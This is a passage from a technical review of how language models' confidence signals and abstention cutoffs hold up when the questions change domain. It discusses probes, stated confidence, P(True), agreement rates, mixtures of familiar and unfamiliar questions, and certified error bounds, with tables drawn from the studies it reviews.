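In these cases the probe seems to have learned roughly how often the model succeeds on its training questions and applied that rate to the new ones. The probe trained on SimpleQA was far off on TriviaQA, even though both test factual knowledge. Training success rates can't explain every error, though, since the trivia-trained P(IK) of 2022 was underconfident on GSM8K even though GSM8K was harder for the model than trivia.

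Yang and colleagues found that training probes on mixed datasets helped only partly, as it had in 2022. Probes trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K often did best or second best on other factual and mathematical questions, but gave no consistent gain on MMLU and GPQA, which cover exam questions in many subjects.

Agreement rates did not have this problem because they were not trained on any dataset. Across the three models and seven datasets, the Brier score of agreement over 20 samples stayed between 0.02 and 0.21, while some transferred probes scored above 0.8. But Qwen3-8B was right on only 3% of SimpleQA questions, and its answers agreed with each other too often for that accuracy. Its agreement rate scored 0.15, whereas a constant score of 0 would have got 0.03 or less. An agreement cutoff tuned on an easier dataset would therefore still let through wrong answers on SimpleQA, but it would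 probably abstain more often than the MATH probe, which would answer nearly everything.

The result for code is milder. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that probes trained on a harder programming benchmark still detected correct programs on an easier one, with some loss of performance. Those probes also need access to the model's internals.

### Stated confidence trained on addition and subtraction

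In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers. They wrote arithmetic tasks and divided them into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. For each sub-task, they measured the share of 100 questions that GPT-3 answered correctly and used it as the confidence to learn. If GPT-3 got 61% of a certain kind of subtraction right, the training examples paired its answers on that sub-task with "61%". The answers stayed fixed, so only the stated confidence could change.

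The training set contained addition and subtraction tasks with one right answer. The researchers tested the model on two other sets: "Multiply-divide", which has harder questions with one right answer, and "Multi-answer", which has questions such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". Multi-answer was much easier for GPT-3, whose median accuracy across the question types was 65% there and 21% on the training set.

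The table compares stated confidence with two scores that use token probabilities and with the constant guess that best fit the training set. The calibration error is expected calibration error (ECE), computed over groups with equal numbers of answers.

| Confidence score | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
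|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, trained | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Stated level out of five, trained | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Probability of the answer's words, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant guess | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The researchers used first names such as "john" and "sam" for the five levels because these worked very slightly better than words from "lowest" to "highest".

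The researchers concluded that GPT-3 stayed moderately calibrated after the change of task. On Multi-answer, the stated percentage did much better than the alternatives, but only slightly better than a constant guess of 0.5, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25. On Multiply-divide, the stated percentage only matched the constant guess on the Brier score and had more than twice its calibration error. Both scores from token probabilities did better than the stated percentage there. None of the trained signals was best on both sets.

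The model's stated percentages on Multi-answer were too low because it had learned its confidence from questions it usually got wrong. A cutoff tuned on addition and subtraction would have rejected many correct answers on this easier set. Lin, Hilton and Evans compare this with earlier work on abstention, including work by Kamath and colleagues, where models were overconfident on unfamiliar questions that were harder for them.

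Training in the other direction made the problem worse. When the model learned its confidence from Multiply-divide, the calibration error of the stated percentage was 0.099 on addition and subtraction, where accuracy is similar, but 0.407 on Multi-answer. GPT-3 got so many Multiply-divide questions wrong that the training data rarely included confidence above 50%, which most Multi-answer questions called for. The results also suggest that the model stated only percentages it had seen in training. Training on hard questions can therefore leave a model almost unable to state a confidence above a cutoff of 0.5, whatever the new questions are. If no answers cleared the cutoff on an easy domain, an operator would have to lower the cutoff or retrain the model.

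The model's confidence didn't rest only on surface features. A simple statistical model that the researchers fitted to the number of digits, the operation and the number format had a worse Brier score on Multiply-divide than the five stated levels, 0.177 against 0.127. Fifty addition and subtraction examples in the prompt, without any training, calibrated the model almost as well as training did. Unlike the 20 examples in the P(True) experiments, these came from a different task than the test questions. But this test needed token probabilities, because the researchers averaged over the model's most probable confidence values.

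Lin, Hilton and Evans tested calibration only on short arithmetic questions. They note that the content and format did not shift much and that nobody had yet tested whether the calibration would carry over to subjects such as history or biology.

### P(True) on three increasingly specialised datasets

In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) varied the subject of the questions as well as their difficulty. They used TruthfulQA for general knowledge, MMLU for academic subjects and MedMCQA for questions from medical entrance exams. Five models, ranging from a 3-billion-parameter model to GPT-4.1, wrote free-form answers and then judged them with P(True) and related methods. All the scores came from token probabilities. The table shows P(True) for a single answer.

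| Model | TruthfulQA: accuracy | AUROC | MMLU: accuracy | AUROC | MedMCQA: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 0.71 | 56% | 0.62 | 42% | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60% | 0.51 | 60% | 0.51 | 40% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 0.73 | 48% | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48% | 0.71 | 38% | 0.67 | 19% | 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 36% | 0.57 | 35% | 0.67 | 20% | 0.65 |

Accuracy fell by 16 to 30 percentage points between the general and the medical questions. AUROC changed less, and between MMLU and MedMCQA it barely changed for any model. The researchers conclude that the quality of self-assessed confidence is largely stable across domains and model sizes. The figures behind this conclusion use the best of nine scoring methods for each model and dataset, chosen on the same questions used to evaluate it, which makes the results look somewhat better and steadier than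 they would with a single method.

Kapikiran and colleagues also mention calibration in their conclusion, but they base it on AUROC, which measures ranking. The study therefore supports the 2022 arithmetic result, where the ranking held up on a different task, but leaves open whether a given score still corresponded to the same accuracy. They did not test a cutoff or report coverage.

P(True) was no better than chance for GPT-OSS-120B on any of the three datasets, although other scores from the same model did better. The average probability of the words in its answers, for instance, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.74. A self-evaluation prompt that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

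The study also weakens a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that self-evaluation improved with size within a single family of models. The smallest model in the study had a higher AUROC than GPT-4.1 on both MMLU and MedMCQA. Kadavath and colleagues also found that answers written by smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model judged them, which is one possible reason for this result.

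The fall in accuracy alone could push the error rate on the medical questions over the allowed limit. If a cutoff passed 70% of Gemma-4-E4B's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones on both TruthfulQA and MedMCQA, which is plausible for an AUROC of about 0.7, the error among answered questions would be 38% on TruthfulQA and 71% on MedMCQA. Coverage would fall only from 55% to 46%. Keeping the error at 38% on MedMCQA while still passing 70% of the right answers would mean passing only 10% of the wrong ones, which would take an AUROC of around 0.9.

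## One cutoff for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions

Operators often have to use one cutoff for an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, and rarely switch entirely from one kind of question to another.

Mixing domains can cause ranking errors that neither domain has alone. Suppose half the answers are right in each of two domains. In the first, right answers score 5 and wrong answers score 4. In the second, right answers score 9 and wrong answers score 8. The ranking within each domain is perfect, so a cutoff of 5 in the first and 9 in the second removes every error. In an even mixture, the wrong answers that score 8 rank above the right answers that score 5. With a single cutoff of 5, the model gives all of those wrong answers, and they make up a third of the answers it gives. A single cutoff of 9 removes every error, but the model then answers only a quarter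 of the questions, half as many as it gets right. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) uses this construction to show that a signal with an AUROC of 1 in every domain can have an AUROC of 0.75 on an even mixture of two domains and 0.55 on a mixture of ten.

A mixture of 1,000 questions each from the invented tuning domain and domain B from earlier is a milder case. A cutoff of 0.6 on the agreement rate gives 305 wrong answers out of 1,600 (19%), and a cutoff of 0.9 gives 125 out of 1,000 (12.5%). Both exceed the 12% error budget. If the operator knew where each question came from, the system could answer the 800 tuning-domain questions that score at least 0.6, with 10.6% error, and decline everything from domain B. The single cutoff fails because an agreement rate of 0.6 to 0.8 in the tuning domain is as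 reliable as one of 0.9 or more in domain B.

### Ranking within and between domains

In a mixture, some of the right–wrong pairs behind an AUROC come from one domain, and others combine a right answer from one domain with a wrong answer from another:

AUROC of the mixture = λ × AUROC within domains + (1 − λ) × AUROC between domains

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same domain. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) derives this formula for repeated attempts at the same problem, and the formula also holds for domains. A study that reports AUROC separately for each dataset leaves out the between-domain term.

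Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, measured both text-only signals each way on a benchmark with four sets of questions about audio, images or both, some multiple-choice and some open-ended. They computed the agreement rate from six samples. For stated confidence, they showed the model the question and its answer again and asked it to estimate the probability that the answer was right.

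| Model | Signal | Average AUROC within the four sets | AUROC on all four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Agreement rate | 0.656 | 0.638 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.698 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Agreement rate | 0.593 | 0.599 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.584 |

With MiniCPM, an open model, the two signals tie within the sets, but stated confidence is clearly better on the mixture. Ghinassi and colleagues explain that the model states higher confidence on the sets where it succeeds more often. They consider the mixture's AUROC misleading because a signal can get a high one just by giving easier sets higher scores, which is a good reason to ignore it when judging how well a signal detects errors within a domain. But an operator who applies one cutoff to mixed traffic benefits from higher scores on easier sets, because they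 keep the cutoff from letting through too many answers from the hard sets. The agreement rate probably fell behind on the mixture because the sets differ in answer format. Gemini's two signals barely changed, so MiniCPM's result may not extend to other models.

A figure for the whole mixture can also hide a domain where the signal fails. On the audio questions alone, Gemini's agreement rate had an AUROC of 0.45, so higher agreement went with slightly more errors.

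The best signal can also depend on the mixture. Movahhedrad and colleagues reanalysed 11,019 answers by Stable LM 2 12B, an open model, to exam questions, trivia, school mathematics and questions about a story. They compared 35 confidence scores in pairs. On the half of the data held back for checking, one score beat the other on all four tasks in 239 comparisons, but in 66 of these the winner lost on some mixture of the same tasks. These counts depend on how the researchers marked answers. Of 62 such reversals they had found on the other half, only 13 held up on the held-back half under all three marking methods they tried.

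All 66 reversals disappeared when the researchers replaced each score with its rank among the scores for the same task. With a single cutoff on these ranks, though, the model answers about the same share of questions in every domain, no matter how often it is wrong there. Ranking also requires knowing which domain each question belongs to, and an operator who knows that could instead set a separate cutoff for each domain.

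### BERT on Wikipedia questions and five other datasets

In 2020, Kamath and colleagues studied a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions using BERT, a 2018 Google language model that is tiny by current standards. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions answered by phrases from Wikipedia passages, and used the probability it assigned to its chosen answer as the confidence score.

Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other datasets: NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. One of the remaining four supplied 2,000 labelled questions for training, to represent unfamiliar questions that a developer could foresee. The main results are averages over all 20 pairings of test and training datasets.

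The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, between 40% and 48% on four of the other datasets, and 18% on SearchQA. At these accuracies, about 59% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer in an even mixture combine SQuAD with another dataset, so most of the ranking is between domains. The model's probabilities were poorly suited to this because a given probability corresponded to much higher accuracy on SQuAD than elsewhere. Part of this gap arose because the SQuAD test accepts several answers to a question, while the model had seen only one per question in training. When the researchers accepted only one answer, the probabilities matched accuracy on SQuAD but were still too high on the other datasets.

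To correct for this, the researchers trained a calibrator, a small separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. They trained one version on 4,000 SQuAD questions and another on 2,000 from SQuAD and 2,000 from the third dataset, so both had the same amount of training data.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer | 48.2% | 21.1% |
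| The same, with the third dataset added to BERT's own training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect selector | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Even with perfect selection, BERT can't answer more than about 75% of the questions at 80% accuracy, because it is right on only about 60% of the mixture. The best calibrator closed less than a third of the gap between the share answered using BERT's own probability and this limit.

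Abstaining based on BERT's probability did worse here than simply answering every SQuAD question and declining all the others, which would give 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. That rule requires knowing each question's source, however. When the researchers trained a classifier to recognise SQuAD questions from the same inputs as the calibrator, it gave only 37.9% coverage at 80% accuracy.

A score more like repeated sampling also did well. The researchers ran BERT 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, a method called dropout, and averaged the probability of the chosen answer. This gave 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy without any data from a third dataset. Dropout requires access to the model's internals, so the result is only a hint that agreement rates might work on a mixture.

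### What the calibrator used

The calibrator was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the five highest probabilities that BERT gave to possible answers. Coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 24.6% when the researchers removed all five probabilities, and to 51.7% when they removed passage length. Removing answer length or only the highest probability lowered coverage by less than one percentage point.

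Passage length probably helps because longer passages contain more candidate answers, and because passage lengths differ greatly between datasets, which makes length a clue to where a question came from. The calibrator can learn to treat a probability of 0.6 as less reliable when the passage is unlike those in SQuAD.

The third dataset helped more when it resembled the test dataset. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, helped each other the most, and NewsQA helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Still, the calibrator ranked answers better than BERT's own probability did in all 20 pairings.

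The researchers also varied the proportions of the mixture. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from the other dataset, BERT's probabilities ranked answers about as well as the calibrator did. This suggests that a calibrator helps mainly by putting scores from different domains on a common scale.

Combining the coverage figures with the breakdown of answered questions by dataset shows that, at 80% accuracy, the system answered about 59% of the SQuAD questions with BERT's probability and 76% with the calibrator. It answered about 37% of the questions from the other datasets with either score. Nearly all the extra coverage therefore came from familiar questions that the system had declined with BERT's probability.

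The calibrator is useful only when the unfamiliar domain is not known in advance. When the researchers had labelled questions from the test domain, adding them to BERT's training data and using its probability directly worked better than training a calibrator on them.

An operator who sees only text could train a calibrator on agreement rate, stated confidence, question length and the number of answer options. The calibrator might use the number of options to correct for the high agreement that guessing produces on yes/no questions. Kamath and colleagues did not test text-only signals, so the size of any gain is unknown.

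### Cutoffs chosen after the fact

Each coverage figure in the table is the largest share of questions that the system could answer at the stated accuracy. To find it, the researchers needed to know which answers in the test mixture were right. The figures therefore show how well each score ranks answers across domains, but not how a cutoff fixed in advance would perform.

Based on the published accuracies, an operator who tuned the cutoff on SQuAD to allow at most 20% error would not have needed to decline any questions, because the model was right 81% of the time. With the same cutoff on the even mixture, the model would have answered every question and been wrong about 40% of the time, twice the limit.

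Tuning on a mixture doesn't solve the problem either, because the proportions can change. At the cutoff that gave 80% accuracy on the even mixture, using BERT's probability to decide which questions to answer gave 92% accuracy on SQuAD and 58% on the other datasets. With the calibrator, accuracy was 89% and 60%. In the table below, both cutoffs stay fixed and only the mix of questions changes, assuming the system behaves the same way within each dataset. The figures are approximate because they come from averages over the pairings.

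| Share of questions from SQuAD | BERT's probability: coverage | BERT's probability: error | Calibrator: coverage | Calibrator: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 12% | 68% | 14% |
| 50% | 48% | 21% | 56% | 20% |
| 20% | 42% | 32% | 44% | 30% |
| None | 37% | 42% | 36% | 40% |

The calibrator answers more questions in most mixtures, but its error rises almost as fast as the share of unfamiliar questions grows. A better ranking across domains gives the operator better cutoffs to choose from, but the right one still depends on the mix. Even where the average error meets the budget, people who ask unfamiliar questions get about twice the promised error rate.

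Some of these errors are acceptable answers that the marking scheme rejected. The researchers examined 100 confident "errors" on TriviaQA by a calibrator trained with NewsQA and found that 62 were acceptable. On HotpotQA, 34 of 100 were. An operator who tunes a cutoff with strict text matching will therefore decline more questions than necessary, by an amount that varies between domains.

### Later comparisons of selection methods

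*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) compared the highest answer probability with dropout, several calibrators and label smoothing, which is a change to training. The comparison used BERT and 17 datasets for question answering, detecting duplicate sentences, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. No other method was consistently and considerably better than the highest probability.

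For question answering, they trained on SQuAD and tested on the five other datasets that Kamath and colleagues used. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error among answered questions averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Confidence score | SQuAD | Average of the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Highest answer probability | 6.7% | 46.7% |
| Dropout, average of 30 runs | 6.0% | 44.4% |
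| Random-forest calibrator | 6.2% | 45.9% |
| Calibrator that reads the full text | 14.7% | 60.3% |

The calibrator that had helped in 2020 gained less than a point here, but the two results are compatible. Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on data from the original domain and tested each unfamiliar dataset separately before averaging. Kamath and colleagues had also found almost no advantage in a similar, unmixed condition. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about mixtures. It does show that a more elaborate score won't necessarily do better within a new domain, and that errors there were about seven times as frequent with each of the first three scores.

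In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) trained calibrators on SQuAD and one other dataset and tested them on the four remaining ones. With HotpotQA as the extra dataset, a calibrator using the earlier kind of inputs raised coverage at 80% accuracy by 1.4 points compared with using the model's highest probability as the confidence score. With Natural Questions, it raised coverage by 5.6 points. The test datasets differed slightly between the two cases, but the difference in gains fits the earlier finding that HotpotQA has little in common with the others. Adding BERT's internal representation of the question and passage to the inputs increased the gains to between 4 and 12 points.

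Zhang, Gong and Choi also built a calibrator without access to the answering model's internals. It used a separate, general-purpose BERT to represent the question and passage, and learned from a few thousand examples which questions the answering model got right. On unfamiliar datasets, it sorted answers into right and wrong with 62.3% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for the highest probability. Full-text calibrators did poorly in the 2022 comparison, but they were trained on one domain and the 2021 version on two, which may explain the difference. In a plot of the representations, HotpotQA and SQuAD were almost perfectly separated, while right and wrong answers overlapped much more. Such a calibrator may therefore learn mostly how hard each domain is, which helps in a mixture of known domains but may mislead in a new one.

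*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested a newer method related to the calibrator, a trained selector that decides whether to show Qwen3-14B's answers. On TriviaQA, the selector had higher coverage and lower error than a calibrated confidence filter, but the results were not enough to show that it abstains reliably across datasets.

### Questions with no answer

Some real traffic also contains unanswerable questions, such as those that rest on a false premise. Kamath and colleagues tested whether their scores could detect such questions in SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage doesn't answer. Even with the best possible cutoff for this test, the calibrator scored 54.0% and the highest probability 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the most common response. Predicting whether the model will answer wrongly is a different task from detecting whether an answer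 exists, and neither score worked well for both.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared a single cutoff with separate cutoffs for answerability and correctness. The system could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and had to keep wrong answers within a separate limit of 50%. With an eight-billion-parameter model, one cutoff on answer confidence kept 31% of the correct answers while meeting both limits, and separate cutoffs kept 75%. The answerability score came from the model's internal states. Prompting a model to check the premises of questions was a poor substitute, because the model challenged sound premises as readily as false ones.

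## Cutoffs with an error guarantee, used on another dataset

A cutoff that just meets the error budget on a few hundred tuning questions may do so by luck. To certify a cutoff, an operator adds a margin so that the true error stays within the budget with a chosen probability, usually 90% or 95%. The margin accounts only for chance in the draw of tuning questions. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested cutoffs chosen this way on questions from another source.

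### From a count of errors to a certified cutoff

The operator picks a candidate cutoff, counts the n tuning questions that reach it and the k of them that the model gets wrong, and computes the Clopper–Pearson upper bound U, which solves:

Σ C(n, i) × U^i × (1 − U)^(n − i) = δ, for i from 0 to k

The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors among n answers if the true error rate were U. The right side, δ, is the operator's accepted risk of a false certificate, here 5%. If the true rate were above U, k or fewer errors would occur less than 5% of the time. The cutoff passes if U is within the budget. With no errors, the formula reduces to U = 1 − δ^(1/n), so certifying a 10% budget takes at least 29 answers, even if all of them are correct.

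The table applies the bound to the invented set of 200 questions from the first section, with the agreement rate as the signal.

| Cutoff | Questions answered | Wrong | Measured error | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80 | 4 | 5.0% | 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 110 | 7 | 6.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.8 | 130 | 11 | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| 0.7 | 150 | 18 | 12.0% | 17.3% |

The operator there accepted 10% error and chose a cutoff of 0.8. None of these cutoffs can be certified at 10%, so a system that required certification would decline every question. With an error limit of 12%, the 0.9 cutoff can be certified.

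Real stated confidence gives similar results. On Ortiz's video questions, Gemini's answers with a stated confidence of 0.71 or more had an error rate of 9.4%, just under a 10% limit, but the upper bound on that rate is 13.7%. The cutoff of 0.92 passes, with one error in 52 answers and an upper bound of 8.8%. Requiring the bound to be within the limit would therefore have cut coverage from 64% to 17%.

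If an operator computes the bound for a hundred cutoffs and keeps the loosest one that passes, the risk of choosing an over-budget cutoff is more than 5%, because each over-budget cutoff on the list could pass by luck. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses Learn-then-Test to avoid this. Candidate cutoffs are proposed on one half of the labelled questions and tested on the other half, from the strictest to the loosest. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last cutoff that passed. That cutoff can be over budget only if the first over-budget cutoff tested passes, and the chance of that is at most δ, however many candidates there are.

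The fixed order has a drawback because it starts with the strictest cutoff, which leaves the fewest answers and so has the widest margin. In one of the six runs with a 5% budget, the strictest cutoff failed and ended the test, although looser ones would have passed.

### The assumption behind the certificate

The guarantee requires the tuning questions and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from one pool meet this condition. Questions from two datasets usually don't, because knowing whether a question came from the tuning set or the new set would help predict whether the model gets it wrong.

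The error count and the bound computed from it remain correct for the tuning domain. The guarantee fails when the operator applies the bound to questions from another domain, because doing so assumes that a new question that reaches the cutoff is as likely to be answered wrongly as a tuning question that reached it. The procedure uses only tuning questions, so it doesn't test this assumption.

In the invented set of 1,000 tuning questions, the cutoff of 0.6 now narrowly fails a 12% error budget, because 85 errors in 800 answers give a bound of 12.6%. The cutoff of 0.9 passes, with 25 errors in 500 answers and a bound of 6.9%. That bound still holds in domain A, but the error in domain B is 20%, almost three times as high. A larger tuning set would not help, because with 100,000 questions the bound would fall to about 5% and the error in domain B would still be 20%.

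### A different mix of easy and hard questions

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, certified cutoffs for Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, three open models, with an error budget of 10% and 95% confidence. Their signal was the token probability a model gave to its chosen option relative to the other options. In each of 500 trials, they randomly split the 1,172 science questions of ARC Challenge, most of which have four options, into a tuning half and a test half.

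Even without any change of domain, the error on the test half exceeded the budget in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the 5% that the guarantee allows. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small tuning sets. But small samples widen the bound without invalidating it, so two other causes are more likely. The procedure tries 100 cutoffs and keeps the loosest one that passes, without testing them in a fixed order. The evaluation also counts a trial as over budget when the measured error is above 10%, which can happen by chance when the true error is slightly lower.

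The researchers then changed the mix of questions. They sorted questions into easy, medium and hard thirds by the model's own score, tuned the cutoff on equal shares of each, and tested it on a set that was 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy. Because the score defined the groups, this changed the score distribution but not the reliability curve, as in domain A. They repeated the test using another model's score to judge difficulty, so that the reliability curve could change too.

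| Share of trials over the 10% budget | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix, one cutoff | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| More hard questions (own score), one cutoff | 47% | 32% | 15% |
| More hard questions (own score), a cutoff per group | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| More hard questions (another model's score), one cutoff | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| More hard questions (another model's score), a cutoff per group | 2% | 2% | 7% |

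The 47% is the share of trials with an overrun and doesn't measure the size of each one. Qwen's average error under the changed mix was 9.9%, up from 7.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so most overruns must have been small. The result still matters to an operator who has promised a limit, because after a modest change in the mix the limit held in only about half the trials.

Separate cutoffs work here because when every group's error is below 10%, the error in any mixture of the groups is too, provided that the questions within each group stay the same. The operator must know which group a question belongs to, and a kind of question missing from the tuning set has no cutoff of its own.

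A certificate that covers several groups needs a wider margin, since each group adds a chance of error. Salem and colleagues arrange the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top and the difficulty levels at the bottom, and divide the 5% risk equally among the groups, which leaves 1% each for five groups. The method first checks each question against the cutoff of its most specific group and, if it fails, against the cutoffs of the broader ones. When the mix of questions was unchanged, no trial exceeded the error limit for Qwen or Llama. Coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama, while Gemma answered only 8.4% of questions.

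Most of that safety came from answering fewer questions. When the researchers set a single cutoff to match the tree's coverage, it protected the worst-off difficulty group about as well as the tree did in five of six comparisons, all except Gemma under the changed mix. However, setting that cutoff required knowing the tree's coverage on the test questions in advance, which an operator would not know. The ordinary single cutoff, which had higher coverage, left the worst-off group over the error budget in 70% to 96% of trials.

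### From MMLU-Pro to ARC

Salem and colleagues also tested cutoffs tuned on MMLU-Pro on ARC. MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions are much harder for these models. With its certified cutoff, Llama answered 9.1% of the questions on MMLU-Pro. On ARC, it answered 28.8% with the same cutoff and 69.5% with one tuned on ARC. Qwen and Gemma answered no ARC questions with their MMLU-Pro cutoffs.

Qwen and Gemma had no cutoff to carry over from MMLU-Pro, because both got more than 56% of its questions wrong and no cutoff met the 10% budget there. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that these models' scores shifted more between the datasets than Llama's did. Llama's cutoff did transfer but was far too strict, as one would expect after tuning on harder questions.

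The table shows how Llama's coverage on ARC changed as the researchers added labelled ARC questions.

| Labelled questions used for tuning | 0 from ARC | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro only | 28.8% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, weighted to resemble ARC | 37.8% | 37.8% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| ARC only | 0% | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
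| Both sets pooled | 28.8% | 32.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% | 38.6% | 41.7% |

Pooling the MMLU-Pro and ARC labels helped with 25 or 50 ARC labels but hurt from 100 onwards, because the many errors on MMLU-Pro kept the error bound high. A pooled certificate also applies to the pool as a whole, and it holds for ARC alone only if ARC is no harder than MMLU-Pro. Weighting recovered about nine points of coverage without ARC labels. It can correct for a different mix of question types, but it cannot detect a higher error rate on questions of the same type. Salem and colleagues report the coverage of these transferred cutoffs but not their error.

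They do report errors for moving a cutoff from easier to harder questions. With difficulty judged by another model, Qwen's cutoff tuned on the easy ARC questions gave 23.3% error on the hard ones, more than twice the error budget. In the opposite direction, with difficulty judged by the model's own score, the model answered none of the easy questions when using a cutoff tuned on the hard ones, although with a cutoff tuned on the easy questions it answered all of them with 0.8% error.

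A new prompt can make an old cutoff unsuitable, just as new questions can. When the researchers asked Qwen to reason step by step on ARC, the cutoff tuned on the default prompt gave 20.3% error at 67.4% coverage, while one tuned on the new prompt gave 6.7% error at 36.0% coverage. For Llama and Gemma, the old cutoffs became too strict. They gave 4.3% and 4.8% error with the reasoning prompt, and new cutoffs would have let each model answer about 11 percentage points more of the questions. An operator therefore can't tell from the change of prompt alone whether the old cutoff has become too loose or too strict.

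### Zero coverage after recalibration

The second pair of datasets was Natural Questions and TriviaQA, neither of which gives answer options. The system answered no TriviaQA questions under any strategy, with up to 500 new labels. Salem and colleagues conclude that the two datasets differ too much in difficulty, answer style and scores for a cutoff to transfer.

That explanation could account for the failure of the Natural Questions cutoff, but not for the failure of a cutoff tuned on TriviaQA alone. If no cutoff can be certified even with 500 labels from the new domain, the problem lies within that domain. Because of the model, the score, the marking or some combination of them, even the most confident answers were wrong too often to meet a 10% error limit.

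The study doesn't show which of several possible causes was responsible. The models are small and may know too few of the answers. The main score is defined over printed options, so its replacement for free-text answers may have ranked them less well. Marking may also have contributed, since Kamath and colleagues found that strict text matching rejects many acceptable answers on TriviaQA. Salem and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping some of the tuning labels on ARC. Qwen's coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6% with 5% of labels flipped, and to 8.5% with 10% flipped. If marking rejects one acceptable answer in ten, even a perfect signal appears to have an error of about 10%, so a certificate at that error budget is out of reach.

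At least one signal has worked on TriviaQA. PaLM's agreement rate allowed high coverage there, but PaLM is a larger model, the error target was a looser 20%, and the cutoff had no error guarantee.

An operator can separate the two kinds of failure by trying to certify a cutoff on each dataset's own labels. If the tuning domain yields no cutoff, as with Qwen and Gemma on MMLU-Pro, there is nothing to transfer. If the new domain yields none, as on TriviaQA, the signal is too weak or the model too inaccurate for that error budget, and resetting the cutoff won't help. Transfer is in question only when both domains support a cutoff. The only clear case in the two dataset pairs is Llama's move from MMLU-Pro to ARC, which reduced coverage.

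### A learned score against the highest probability

Saeed and colleagues studied decision models, which are language models that choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on four familiar tasks and compared two signals built from token probabilities. The first was the highest probability among the options. The second was a learned score, produced by a small statistical model that predicts errors from the highest probability, its gap to the runner-up, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options.

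The researchers set the cutoffs for both signals with the Learn-then-Test procedure, using a 10% error budget and 90% confidence. They tuned them on questions from the four familiar tasks and from two others, science questions and emotion labelling, which stood in for unknown future changes. They then tested the cutoffs on nine changed datasets, including bank customers' requests with 77 possible categories, financial tweets, MMLU exam questions, news with altered proportions of topics, and familiar questions with reordered or reworded options. Three training runs per model gave 27 tests.

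| Signal and tuning data | 0.6B: coverage | 0.6B: error | 0.6B: tests over budget | 4B: coverage | 4B: error | 4B: tests over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, all six tasks | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned score, all six tasks | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| Learned score, familiar tasks only | 35.4% | 5.3% | 4 of 27 | 61.2% | 6.6% | 6 of 27 |
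| Learned score, stricter of two cutoffs | 35.0% | 5.2% | 3 of 27 | 52.0% | 3.6% | 2 of 27 |

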